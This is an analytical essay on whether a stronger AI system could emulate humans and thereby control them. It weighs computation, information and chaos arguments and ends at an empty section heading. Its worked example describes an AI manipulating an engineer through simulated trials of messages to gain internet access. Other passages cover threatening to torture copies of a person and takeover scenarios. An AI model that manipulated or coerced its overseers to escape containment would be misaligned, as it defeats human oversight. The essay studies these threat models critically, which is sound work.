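# Can a more capable system emulate and therefore control a less capable one?

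## The argument that a stronger system could emulate and control a weaker one

According to the emulation argument, an AI system much more capable than its opponents could run a working copy of them, watch what the copy does, and prepare a counter before they act. Some accounts of how people might lose control of AI systems depend on this argument. If it is sound, human resistance looks pointless, because the system would already have foreseen any plan people made.

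Suppose an AI system needs an engineer's approval to connect to the internet, and she is inclined to refuse. The system has a model of her that responds to text as she would. It sends the model a message, reads the reply, resets the model and tries another wording. After a hundred thousand attempts, one wording gets a yes, and the system sends only that message to the real engineer.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, briefly describes this method under the heading "Hacking Humans". The page is skeptical of the method. Persuasion of this kind needs whole brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to behave as a particular person's brain would, and chaotic activity in the brain may prevent such a simulation. AI Impacts also thinks it plausible that the limit on manipulation is fairly low, and that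 emulating the target is not the way to reach it. The example is still useful for examining the argument because it includes every step.

### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The stronger system has the computing power to run the weaker one.
2. It can learn enough about the weaker one to copy it.
3. The copy's behaviour matches the original's, even if the original resists.
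4. For each action the system predicts, a winning reply exists, and the system can carry it out.
5. Therefore a large enough capability gap gives control.

The four premises depend on different things. Computing power depends on hardware and energy. Learning enough to build the copy depends on access, and the system may have read ten years of the engineer's email and still have no data on the state of her brain this morning. Whether the copy matches her depends on what sort of thing she is, and on whether she does something no copy could reproduce, such as letting a coin decide. Whether a winning reply exists depends on the situation. If the engineer would refuse every possible message, testing a hundred thousand of them on a perfect copy of her would produce only refusals. If she would agree to one of them but company policy requires a second signature, her agreement alone would not get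 the system its connection.

So the conclusion needs all four premises, and "large enough" in the last line depends on a further, unstated assumption that all four become true as the gap grows. A capability gap is the difference between two agents in how well they achieve goals across many tasks, so any claim about one has to specify the tasks and the measure. IBM's chess program Deep Blue was ahead of the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 on one task, chess, by one measure, the score of a six-game match. It ran no copy of Kasparov's mind, and its lead at chess would not have helped it make one. A gap across many tasks might include neuroscience and psychology, but then the premises would be supported by skill at those particular tasks rather than by the size of the gap.

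People who take the danger seriously have raised the problem with treating capability as a single quantity. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. A reader commenting under Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* complained that its author switched between worrying about extremely powerful systems and placing most of the difficulty at intermediate levels, where systems beat humans at some tasks and lose to them at others. The emulation argument concerns extremely powerful systems. A system at an intermediate level might write superb messages but have no way of finding out what the engineer is thinking.

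Emulation means running a copy of another agent's decision process, step by step, so that the same inputs give the same outputs. Prediction is broader and covers any forecast of what an agent will do, even a partly accurate one, whether it comes from emulation, statistics or a rule of thumb. For example, a meteorologist forecasts tomorrow's weather by running a physical model of the atmosphere forward from today's measurements, which imitates the process that produces the weather. For a date three months away, she looks up what the weather on that date has usually been like. AI Impacts notes that beyond about ten days, the detailed model gives worse forecasts than the historical record.

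For the engineer, the statistical method would use a record of how thousands of people in her position had answered similar requests. The system would learn which wording works best on average, but not how she will respond on a particular occasion.

People mostly predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. AI Impacts regards this as the best current method of predicting someone's behaviour, and suggests that it works partly because the two brains have a similar structure. This is a problem for the emulation argument, because a machine with a very different structure would lack that help, however capable it is in other respects, and would have to compensate with data and computation.

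Control means being able to bring about the outcome one wants whatever the other agent does. By this demanding standard, a salesman who wins over four customers in ten has influence over his customers but controls none of them. A threat model states who could cause a harm, with what abilities and by what route. In the engineer's case, the "who" is an AI system in conversation with her, the ability is running an accurate copy of her, and the route is her approval of the connection. Without the copy, there may still be a threat model based on ordinary persuasion, but it is a different one and needs different evidence.

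### A strong and a weak version

The argument has a strong version, in which the more capable system emulates the weaker one perfectly and is therefore certain to control it, and a weak version, in which it only predicts the weaker one better and so has a better chance of controlling it. People discussing the argument can easily switch between the two versions without noticing, but simple arithmetic shows how much they differ.

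Suppose the system has 1,000 candidate messages, and ten of them would in fact win the engineer's consent. (The numbers are invented.) If it picks a message blindly, its chance of success is 1%. With a perfect copy it finds one of the ten and succeeds every time. Now let the copy be right about 95% of messages, wrong about the rest, and equally error-prone in both directions. Of the ten good messages it passes 9.5 on average. Of the 990 useless ones it wrongly passes 49.5. A message that the copy has approved therefore works with probability

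9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%.

That is sixteen times better than guessing, but still far from control. To reach 91%, the copy would have to predict the engineer's response correctly for 99.9% of messages. The fewer messages that would work, the more accurate the copy must be, and few would work on an engineer who is firmly against the request. Running the copy repeatedly helps only if its errors vary randomly between runs. If the system is wrong about some aspect of her, every run repeats the error.

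Even if the system has only a 16% chance of getting approval from each engineer, its chance of at least one yes is about 83% if it can approach ten engineers who can each grant the approval, and the results are independent. With blind guessing it would be just under 10%. So the weak version can be enough for a disaster where the system needs only one success and failures have no consequences for it. Where a failed attempt gets the system reported and shut down, the first refusal may well prevent any further attempts, and the engineers' protection then comes mostly from the system's success rate being 16% rather than 100%.

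The strong version also becomes more ambitious as the plan gets longer. AI Impacts opens its discussion with a story in which a boxed AI system makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice. Her new tone affects the next person she meets, and a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow ends with factories building lethal nanotechnology. AI Impacts calls this kind of argument ridiculous, because a chaotic process somewhere in the chain would make the future unpredictable to any intelligence, and adds that not many people rely on it. Copying one engineer for the length of one reply is modest by comparison, so it would be unfair to dismiss that case because the nanotechnology story is absurd.

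A system could also use emulation to threaten a person without predicting what she will do. It could tell her that it has made many copies of her, all in her exact situation, and that it will torture them unless she obeys. She gives in because she cannot tell whether she is one of the copies. AI Impacts observes that this depends on copies good enough to leave her in real doubt. The threat relies on the same premises about computing power, information and matching behaviour, but the system controls her through the existence of the copies, or her belief that they exist, rather than through a winning reply.

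### Where the idea comes from

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at a single instant, and can analyse all these data. Nothing would be uncertain to this intellect, and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace assumes what the emulation argument has to establish. His intellect has complete information and unlimited powers of calculation, and the laws of nature guarantee that its calculations match what happens. The example has no counterpart to the argument's fourth premise, because the intellect only observes and has no opponent. Laplace introduced it as a contrast with the human mind, which he thought would always remain infinitely far from such knowledge and therefore needs a theory of probability.

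Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* considers the reverse case, in which a weaker mind tries to predict a stronger one. It quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's account of trying to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The article argues that if you could predict exactly which move the chess computer Deep Blue would make in every position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So a weaker player cannot predict a stronger one's exact moves. Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would try to win, and they could be more confident about how its games would end than about any particular move.

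Vinge's point that a weaker player cannot foresee every move of a stronger one does not imply that the stronger player can predict the weaker. The proof works because foreseeing every move would give the weaker player an ability that, by assumption, it lacks. No such contradiction arises when the stronger player foresees the weaker one's moves, so the proof leaves that possibility open without establishing it. The claim that the capability gap makes people predictable needs a separate argument.

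Arbital adds a thought experiment about a chess player called RandomBlue. In each position, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's possible moves is, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but your forecast of the result is very different. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that it has seen something you missed and expect to do worse, whereas the same kind of move from RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner. RandomBlue loses despite being as hard to predict as Deep Blue, which is relevant to the objection that the emulation argument fails because people are unpredictable. In chess, at least, a weak player who becomes harder to predict by playing at random usually plays worse.

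Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, named the wider situation in which one agent cannot hold all of another's possible strategies in mind. His definition is relative to a domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, because the novice cannot imagine every strategy it might use. The novice can easily contain it in the room at large, knowing that it won't reach out and knock the board over. In strong uncontainability, the agent uses facts its opponent doesn't have, so the opponent wouldn't recognise the winning strategy even if shown it beforehand. Yudkowsky's example is a person from the eleventh century looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. A companion article, *Strong uncontainability*, points out that no agent could have this property in every domain, since people can master tic-tac-toe. Even a perfect player can only draw against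 a human who knows the basic strategies, as long as play is confined to the grid.

In the same article, Yudkowsky allows that an agent may be hard to predict without being smarter, which counts against the emulation argument. The agent might be less competent than humans overall but search a part of the strategy space that they handle badly. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. But if a less competent machine can surprise people, less competent people could also surprise a more competent machine. So we can't conclude from a capability gap alone that the stronger side can contain the weaker.

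Arbital's list of advanced properties comes closest to stating this argument. According to the list, an AI system that is "efficient" relative to human civilisation, meaning roughly that humans can never predict an error it will make, could anticipate any tactic a human has thought of. Anticipating every tactic would give the system control only if it could prepare for all of them at once, or react after seeing which one people had chosen. Similarly, a locksmith who can list every way into a house can keep a burglar out by securing them all, but if she can secure only one, she needs to know which one this burglar will choose.

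The same list includes victories from a position of weakness. A sufficiently powerful system might turn $1,000 into a takeover of the stock market within a month, or defeat the world's combined armed forces given a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. Arbital supports these examples with an analogy to Go, where a superhuman player might beat the best human even after giving away two stones. Go shows that skill can outweigh material, but its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a winning line exists if the handicap is small enough. The analogy assumes that markets and wars are also like this, which is the point at issue in the fourth premise.

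The most ambitious form of the idea treats a mind as a security researcher treats software. Beyond testing finished messages on a copy, the system would search a detailed model of what each part of a person's brain is doing for inputs with useful effects, including effects that don't feel like persuasion. Stubbornness would be no defence, because a refusal is also an output the system could try to produce. A person who has just turned down three requests may conclude that she can safely go on talking, and that conclusion may be the effect the system was searching for. This argument is hard to answer if the system has such a model, but the comparison with software assumes that it does. A security researcher can usually get hold of a program and run it as often as she likes, and nobody has ever had that kind of access to a person's mind.

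The argument does not require a machine without limits. Someone can accept that no intelligence could send anything faster than light and still believe that a great enough one could predict what a person will do. The disagreement is over whether predicting a particular person is merely difficult, as chess once was for computers, or impossible for any intelligence. AI Impacts thinks it likely that at least some human behaviour is impossible to predict.

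## What it costs to run a copy of another agent

The emulation argument's first premise is that the stronger system has the computing power to run the weaker one. Computer science supports this premise better than it supports the other three. A single machine can run any other machine's program, and it need not be vastly faster than the machine it copies. The computation required becomes enormous only when the stronger system has to run the copy many times, once for each action it might take.

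### One machine running another's program

Alan Turing showed that one machine can emulate another, using an idealised computer now called a Turing machine. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Because the table is finite, it can be written as a string of zeros and ones, which a second machine can take as input.

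The draft textbook *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) describes a universal machine that runs whatever machine its input describes. It keeps the simulated machine's rule table on one tape, that machine's current state on another, and a copy of its working tape on a third. For each step, the universal machine scans the table for the rule that applies and carries it out.

The overhead is small. If the original machine finishes in T steps, the universal machine finishes in at most

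C × T × log T

steps, where C depends on the original's design but not on its input, and the logarithm is to base 2. The log T comes from machines with several tapes, whose heads move independently. The universal machine packs those tapes into one and has to shift their contents to line them up under a single head. Leaving gaps between the symbols keeps most shifts short. Shifts of about 2^i cells happen only about once in every 2^i steps, so each size of shift adds roughly T steps to the total, and there are about log T sizes. For a run of 10^15 steps, log T is about 50. For a run a thousand times longer, it is about 60.

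The universal machine can be less capable than the machine it emulates, and its rule table can be smaller. With a full description of Deep Blue and enough paper and time, a clerk who had never played chess could work out the moves that beat Kasparov. A capability gap therefore matters to the first premise only through differences in speed and memory.

All this concerns programs, and applying it to people requires a further assumption. According to Arora and Barak, most scientists believe that a Turing machine can simulate any computing device that could physically exist, including one made of neurons. They describe this claim, the Church-Turing thesis, as a belief about the world rather than a theorem. A stronger and more controversial form says that simulating t steps of the device takes at most t^c steps, for some constant c. Even this limit allows very long simulations, since with c =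 2, simulating a run of 10^15 steps could take 10^30.

### Running the opponent and doing the opposite

The best formal support for the emulation argument is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It shows that a machine with more time can solve problems that no machine with less time can. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Diagonalization*, a chapter of the same textbook, prove a simple case. Some yes-or-no problem takes no more than about n^1.5 steps on an input of length n, but no machine can solve it in a fixed multiple of n steps. To prove this, they build a machine called D, which works as follows:

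1. D reads its input x and treats it as the description of some machine M.
2. D runs M on x for n^1.4 steps.
3. If M has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers no.

Suppose that M solves the same problem as D, but in only c × n steps. D needs about c × n × log n steps, times a constant, to run M. For long inputs that is less than n^1.4, so D has time to finish. We can make M's description as long as we like by adding symbols that have no effect. On a long enough description of M, D computes M's answer and gives the other one, which contradicts the assumption that they solve the same problem. So no machine that runs in a fixed multiple of n steps can solve D's problem.

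D copies its opponent, learns what the opponent will do and counters it. This is a simple version of the emulation argument, and in this case it is proved. But the proof assumes everything that the argument's other premises have to establish. D receives an exact description of M, and M always gives the same answer to the same input. D always has a winning reply, because M answers yes or no and D can give the opposite answer. In the engineer's case, there may be no winning reply. D also needs to differ from M on only one input, and the theorem doesn't show that D is better than M at any task people care about.

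The theorem suggests that forecasting an agent's choices might take as much computing as the agent itself uses. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on physics and free will, Aaronson (2013) argues that this would not protect one agent, Bob, from being predicted by another, Alice, who "only needs a bit more computational power than Bob has". As an analogy, Aaronson notes that a program with n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n^2 steps.

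Aaronson's figure describes what happens for extremely large n. The extra factor of n^0.0001 has to cover the overhead of simulation, and with the log T overhead of a universal Turing machine, it does so only once n has more than 55,000 digits. For problems of ordinary size, Alice might need ten or a hundred times Bob's computing power. This barely weakens Aaronson's point, because a system with a large enough lead in computing power could still run the simulation. He then sets computing aside and asks whether Alice could physically gather the information she needs about Bob.

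### A single predictor for every opponent

A system might use one general method that learns to predict any opponent, instead of copying each one separately. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) works out how complex such a method would have to be. He treats behaviour as an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows the predictor unlimited data, time and memory.

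For any predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its forecast. (A person who has seen a forecast of her own choice can do much the same.) That program is just the predictor's program plus a few lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Any predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

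A complexity of about n is also enough. Legg constructs a predictor that runs all programs of length n or less side by side and forecasts with one that fits the observations so far. The predictor's own program is short, but at n = 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, it has some 2.5 × 10^30 candidate programs to run.

So the theorem doesn't rule out a general predictor that is at least as complex as its opponents, but we can infer little from it about any particular opponent. Legg also shows that a trivial predictor, which always forecasts 0, learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated the beginning. Similarly, one line of code can predict an engineer who refuses every request. The theorem guarantees success only in the long run, so the predictor might still be making mistakes when a ten-exchange conversation ends.

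### What emulation cannot shorten

Some processes have shortcuts. For example, you can work out which day of the week 1 January 3000 will be without counting the days in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems whose behaviour we can calculate step by step have no such shortcuts. He called this computational irreducibility, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes it as having to go through all the earlier steps to know step n.

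This definition is too strict. A program might pass through states slightly different from the system's own and correct the difference at the end. It would then count as avoiding the original steps even though it saved no work. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a definition that allows for such near-copies. They prove that if a system is irreducible in this sense, no computation can reach its nth state faster than the simulation itself. They also show that no one can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² n, because every program running on it would speed up too, which would contradict the time hierarchy theorem.

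An emulator doesn't need a shortcut, because it goes through all the steps. It can still get the answer early by running on a faster computer, a possibility that *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) explicitly leaves open. Irreducibility means that a detailed forecast takes a minimum amount of computing, roughly as much as the target does. It also makes speed important, because if the copy of the engineer thinks at her pace, it reaches her decision when she does. Extra processors would let the system run more copies at once, but they wouldn't produce the answer sooner where each step depends on the one before.

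Predicting a system may take less computation if the forecaster doesn't need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on elementary cellular automata. Each of these is a row of cells with the value 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. For each of the 256 possible rules, they looked for a way to group the cells into blocks and discard detail so that the blocks followed a rule of their own. They succeeded for 240. Under rule 146, for instance, the cells look random, but if you group them in threes and count a block as 1 only when all its cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, which is simple.

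The engineer's yes or no is also a coarse fact about her brain, and it might be predictable even if the firing of her neurons is not. But the predictable part of a system may not be the useful part. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved irreducible, and the simple forecast they found for it was that a certain pattern of five cells never appears after the start.

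Two impossibility results seem to offer a stronger defence against prediction. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Arora and Barak show that no Turing machine can do this in every case, and their proof again relies on giving the opposite of a predicted answer. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can decide which programs have it. For example, no general method can decide whether a program answers yes to at least one possible message.

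Both results are about behaviour with no time limit, and they mean there is no general method for finding out whether a program like the engineer's would ever say yes to anything. This doesn't apply once there is a time limit. Arora and Barak describe a universal machine with a counter, which runs any program for at most t steps and gives either its output or a signal that it didn't finish. A system with the engineer's program and a list of 1,000 messages could therefore find out whether any of them would get a yes within an hour, by running the program for up to an hour on each.

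Irreducibility theorems have a similar limitation. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that for a single finite result, the fastest program is always one that just prints the answer. Nobody can write that program without already having the answer, but because it exists, the theorems can't rule out forecasting one particular decision with little computation.

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims to prove that outsiders can never fully predict a truly autonomous agent. The questions the preprint calls undecidable are about whether something will ever happen, and its proof uses the agent's environment as the unlimited tape of a universal machine. The preprint also includes a lemma that it is decidable whether a machine with bounded memory will stop, because such a machine has only finitely many configurations. An engineer at her desk for an hour is much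 closer to the bounded machine than to the one with unlimited tape.

### Searching for the winning message

A forecast may be possible in principle but require too much computation. Testing messages on a copy of an agent takes one run per message, and the number of runs multiplies over a conversation.

Suppose a conversation has ten exchanges, and in each one the system considers 20 possible messages and the engineer thinks for six minutes before replying. If emulating her brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s (basic arithmetic operations per second), emulating her reply to one message takes 360 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^17 operations, and one complete conversation takes 3.6 × 10^18.

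There are 20 possible conversations after the first exchange, 400 after the second and about 10^13 after the tenth. The system can save the state of the copy at every branching point, so that it never has to replay an opening that several conversations share. To try everything, it still has to run

20 + 20^2 + ... + 20^10 ≈ 1.08 × 10^13

exchanges, at a total cost of about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. That is over 120 million years of emulated thought. If training a large language model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 2025 estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the search costs as much as some 8,000 such training runs. A single conversation with the copy costs less than a hundred-millionth of one run.

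The copy saves the system from having to allow for every reply the engineer might plausibly give. Without it, 20 plausible replies to each message would mean 400 continuations per exchange and about 10^26 complete conversations. The copy saves less work if her replies depend partly on chance, because the system then has to run each message through the copy several times to learn how often she gives each answer.

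Pruning reduces the computation much further. Suppose the system scores the unfinished conversations after each exchange by how well they are going and keeps only the best five. The first exchange takes 20 runs and each of the other nine takes 100, for a total of 920. Those runs take 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about twelve billion times less than trying everything. If the system keeps only the best conversation each time, it needs 200 runs.

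Pruning could discard the conversation that would have worked. A remark that annoys the engineer in the second exchange might be the reason she trusts the system in the eighth. A half-finished conversation has no simple score like the piece count in chess, which gives a rough idea of who is winning. The system would need good judgement about where conversations are heading, and with good enough judgement it could choose persuasive messages without running a copy of her.

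### How much computing a brain takes

The assumed 10^15 FLOP/s could be far too low or far too high. AI Impacts lists published estimates from 10^11 (John von Neumann's, from 1958) to 10^43, many of them taken from a summary by Open Philanthropy. Multiplying the number of synapses by the rate at which neurons fire gives 10^12 to 10^17, and allowing for more complicated behaviour inside each neuron gives 10^16 to 10^19. Modelling proteins and other fine structures takes about 10^21, and modelling the random motion of molecules takes 10^43. Most neuroscientists in an informal poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the answer between 10^18 and 10^25.

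The costs for the engineer vary just as widely. The pruned search in this table keeps five conversations after each exchange.

| Assumed computing per brain (FLOP/s) | One conversation (FLOP) | Pruned search (FLOP) | Full search (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 (von Neumann) | 3.6 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^16 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| 10^15 (worked example) | 3.6 × 10^18 | 3.3 × 10^20 | 3.9 × 10^30 |
| 10^18 (low end of the poll) | 3.6 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^33 |
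| 10^25 (high end of the poll) | 3.6 × 10^28 | 3.3 × 10^30 | 3.9 × 10^40 |
| 10^43 (motion of molecules) | 3.6 × 10^46 | 3.3 × 10^48 | 3.9 × 10^58 |

On the lowest estimate, even the full search takes less computation than training one large model. At the top of the poll's range, emulating a single conversation would take as much computation as about 70 training runs, and on the 10^43 estimate, no realistic computer could finish emulating it.

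The estimates vary so widely partly because they measure different things. Some start from the computing needed to do the retina's job and scale it up to the whole brain, which gives 10^12 to 10^15. That may be a fair guide to what a machine needs to see or reason as well as a person, but the emulation argument requires a machine that gives this particular engineer's replies. Aaronson also distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass for human in conversation. A particular brain is likely to need more detail, so the low estimates are probably too low for the emulation argument, though nobody knows how much detail is enough.

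In many catastrophe scenarios the opponent is a group of people with their own computers. Running copies of a five-person committee takes only about five times as much computation as running a copy of one person. But if the system can send each member a different message, chosen from 20 options, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, combinations at every exchange. Over ten exchanges that makes about 10^65 possible conversations, and even a pruned search has to choose among millions of options at each step.

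If the committee's decisions depend on what its computers calculate, the emulator has to reproduce those calculations too. A check that takes 10^20 FLOP per message would require nearly 280 times as much computation as six minutes of one person's thought at 10^15 FLOP/s. The emulator can reuse a result that is the same in many branches, but where the results differ and there is no shortcut for computing them, it has to run the check again each time.

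Suppose a system has 1,000 times the computing power of its opponents, counting both their brains and their machines. Ignoring overhead, it can run 1,000 copies of them at their own pace. If each exchange has 20 options, it can follow every branch for two exchanges but not three. With a million times their computing power, it could follow every branch for four.

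## What must be known about an agent to copy it

The estimates above of how much search is needed assume that the system already has a copy of the engineer. To build one, it would need to know the rules by which her brain turns one state into the next. It would need to know her present state, down to how tired she is and what she was thinking about a moment ago. It would also need to know her future inputs, because her reply may change if a colleague leans over and asks what she is typing.

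The emulation argument's second premise is that the stronger system can learn the agent's rules, state and inputs. Her rules change slowly and she shares many of them with other people, so a patient observer might learn them over years. Her state, however, changes from second to second. Many of her inputs come from other people, and to predict a colleague's question, the system might need a copy of the colleague too.

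### How fast a small error grows

Even perfect knowledge of the rules may not be enough if the measurement of the state is slightly wrong. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger 2023, AI Impacts) works this out for a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces at constant speed and without friction between three round disks at the corners of a triangle. The rules require only school geometry, and the only difficulty is knowing exactly where the ball is.

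Suppose the ball is heading for a disk of radius r, along a line that would miss the disk's centre by a distance b. It strikes at an angle θ from head-on, where b = r sin θ. Now send a second ball along a parallel path, a tiny distance e to one side. Its angle differs from the first ball's by e / (r cos θ), which is at least e / r. A ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrives, so the bounce doubles this difference, and the two paths spread apart at an angle of at least 2e / r. By the time the balls have crossed a gap g to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

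2g × e / r.

With Heninger's figures, a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, each bounce makes the error at least five times larger.

An error that starts at size d therefore grows to about d × 5^n after n bounces. Starting from the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. One ball could then hit the next disk dead centre while the other missed it completely. If L is the largest error that leaves a forecast useful, we can set d × 5^n equal to L and solve for n:

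n = ln(L / d) / ln 5.

For L = 2 cm and an atom-sized d, n is 11.9 bounces. Measuring the ball's position 1,000 times more precisely adds only ln 1,000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces, each time.

Heninger regards 12 bounces as the limit for any intelligence, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring a position more precisely than an atom's width without making the speed uncertain. This overstates the effect on something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow an initial error as small as about 10^-17 metres, which gives about 22 bounces. The practical limit is probably closer to Heninger's, because the atoms in the ball and the disks are always jiggling. His larger point still holds, because measuring ten million times more precisely would add only ten bounces.

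Skilled pinball players avoid this unpredictability. Heninger describes how they catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to them, so they score most of their points where the ball's path is predictable. A system built to predict people might likewise look for decisions that don't depend on anything so sensitive to small differences.

### Chaos in brains

Physicists call a system chaotic if small errors in its state grow exponentially, as they do in pinball. The Lyapunov time measures how quickly this happens. It is the time in which a small error becomes about 2.7 times as large. The prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no better than a long-run average, is then roughly

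Lyapunov time × ln(L / d),

with L and d as before.

AI Impacts reports that single neurons, small networks of neurons and the networks in sense organs all behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. Where they are chaotic, the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. A copy with a small enough initial error can match chaotic behaviour for many Lyapunov times, so it doesn't quite follow, as AI Impacts concludes, that even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the chaotic parts of a brain's behaviour within a second. With a Lyapunov time of one second and an initial error of one part in a billion, the copy would match for about 21 seconds. But to match for the six minutes that the engineer takes over a reply, it would need an initial error of about one part in 10^156, which no instrument could achieve.

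The evidence for chaos is much better in single neurons than in decisions. Electrical recordings from the whole brain are unpredictable, but AI Impacts notes that it is hard to tell chaos from noise in them, except in unusual cases such as an epileptic seizure. Chaos would make the engineer's answer unpredictable in principle only if errors grew at every level, from atoms through proteins and neurons to her behaviour. If the errors averaged out at any level, a model built at that level could ignore everything smaller. AI Impacts acknowledges that error growth across every level is hard to demonstrate, but thinks it likely in at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances.

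Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, describe these questions as partly unsolved. They think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. AI Impacts supports it by arguing that natural selection would probably have removed chaos from brains if it were useless. This is weak evidence about decisions, because the chaos might be a harmless side effect or useful for something other than deciding.

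Parts of the nervous system are not chaotic. According to Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014), about 40,000 neurons control the heart, and they are so regular and self-contained that a transplanted heart can beat for a decade or more without any control from its new owner's brain. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* is more relevant to the engineer. It analysed between 3 and 12 days of continuous recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of twenty people as they talked, slept and used their phones or computers. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted what they were doing. When their behaviour changed, the networks moved chaotically through many configurations in bursts of rapid activity. If deliberate decisions follow the same pattern, the engineer would be hardest to predict when she is changing her mind, which is when the system most needs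 to predict her.

One could still object that exact prediction is unnecessary, because long-run averages can be useful for people, as they are for the weather. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. They add that in more complicated systems the statistics may change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. For example, a tiny event at breakfast could make the engineer suspicious all day, and a forecast based on her average mood would then be wrong throughout.

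A commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* took the statistical reply further, arguing that chaos has no predictable effects, so a random number generator could contribute whatever chaos contributes to human abilities. The commenter also thought that forecasting a specific person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead would be "a crazy thing to expect". These claims are consistent, because even if her friends noticed no difference between the engineer and a copy with random numbers in place of her microscopic noise, the copy would still answer differently from her whenever the answer depended on the noise.

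Suppose that, because of noise, she would agree to a certain message on three mornings out of ten. The system can learn the 30% from the copy, but not whether today is one of those mornings. It can still test other messages on the copy and send the one she is most likely to accept. If she would refuse on every morning, chaos makes no difference. So if chaos does affect her decisions, the strong version of the emulation argument fails in borderline cases. The weak version, in which the system only needs better odds, mostly holds.

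### Whether physics allows the measurement

Aaronson's standard already allows for this reply. He asks whether any technology consistent with the laws of physics could gather enough information about a person, without destroying her, to give accurate probabilities for what she will do. Ordinary randomness wouldn't prevent that. He thinks the real obstacle would be a physical limit on gathering the information, and that nobody yet knows whether there is one.

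His candidate for such an obstacle is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which shows that no procedure can take a system in an arbitrary quantum state and produce two systems in that state. The state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β can vary continuously. Measuring the qubit gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information. Copying it is impossible because the two copies together would have a state containing the terms α², αβ and β², and quantum mechanics allows only operations that are linear in α and β. The theorem doesn't apply if you know how someone prepared the state, because you can then prepare it again.

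A quantum state in the brain would matter for copying a person only if something amplified it. Aaronson describes a possible route, in which an electron absorbs a single photon and slightly shifts a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the pores that help determine whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons follow. Whether this happens, how long it takes and whether it changes any decisions are open empirical questions. Aaronson also imagines tiny robots that swarm through a brain and record everything relevant to thought. They could do this without affecting the person's thinking if the relevant detail stops many orders of magnitude above the scale of quantum states, but if it extends down to that scale, they must disturb what they measure.

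Aaronson recalls an objection that the no-cloning theorem is unnecessary here, since brains are hard to copy for countless ordinary reasons. He replies that speculative technology could overcome any practical obstacle, so only a law of physics could settle what is possible in principle. Both sides have a point. Only a law of physics could protect the engineer from a system with unlimited technology, but ordinary obstacles may be enough against a system limited to the instruments of the next ten years.

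The no-cloning theorem could also limit statistical prediction. Aaronson explores the idea that some quantum states have survived from the early universe without leaving any record that a predictor could read, and that brains amplify them. People's choices would then lack even well-defined probabilities from an outsider's point of view, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. He claims only that the idea is coherent and testable.

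So far, brain scans help little in predicting what a person will do. Aaronson cites an experiment by Soon and colleagues, who used scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press at least four seconds in advance, and were right about 60% of the time. Aaronson also wrote a simple program that predicted a user's next key press from patterns in their previous ones, with about 70% accuracy. The tasks were different, so these figures don't show that scans are worse than patterns in past behavior, but neither method comes close to emulating a person.

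### Where brain emulation stands

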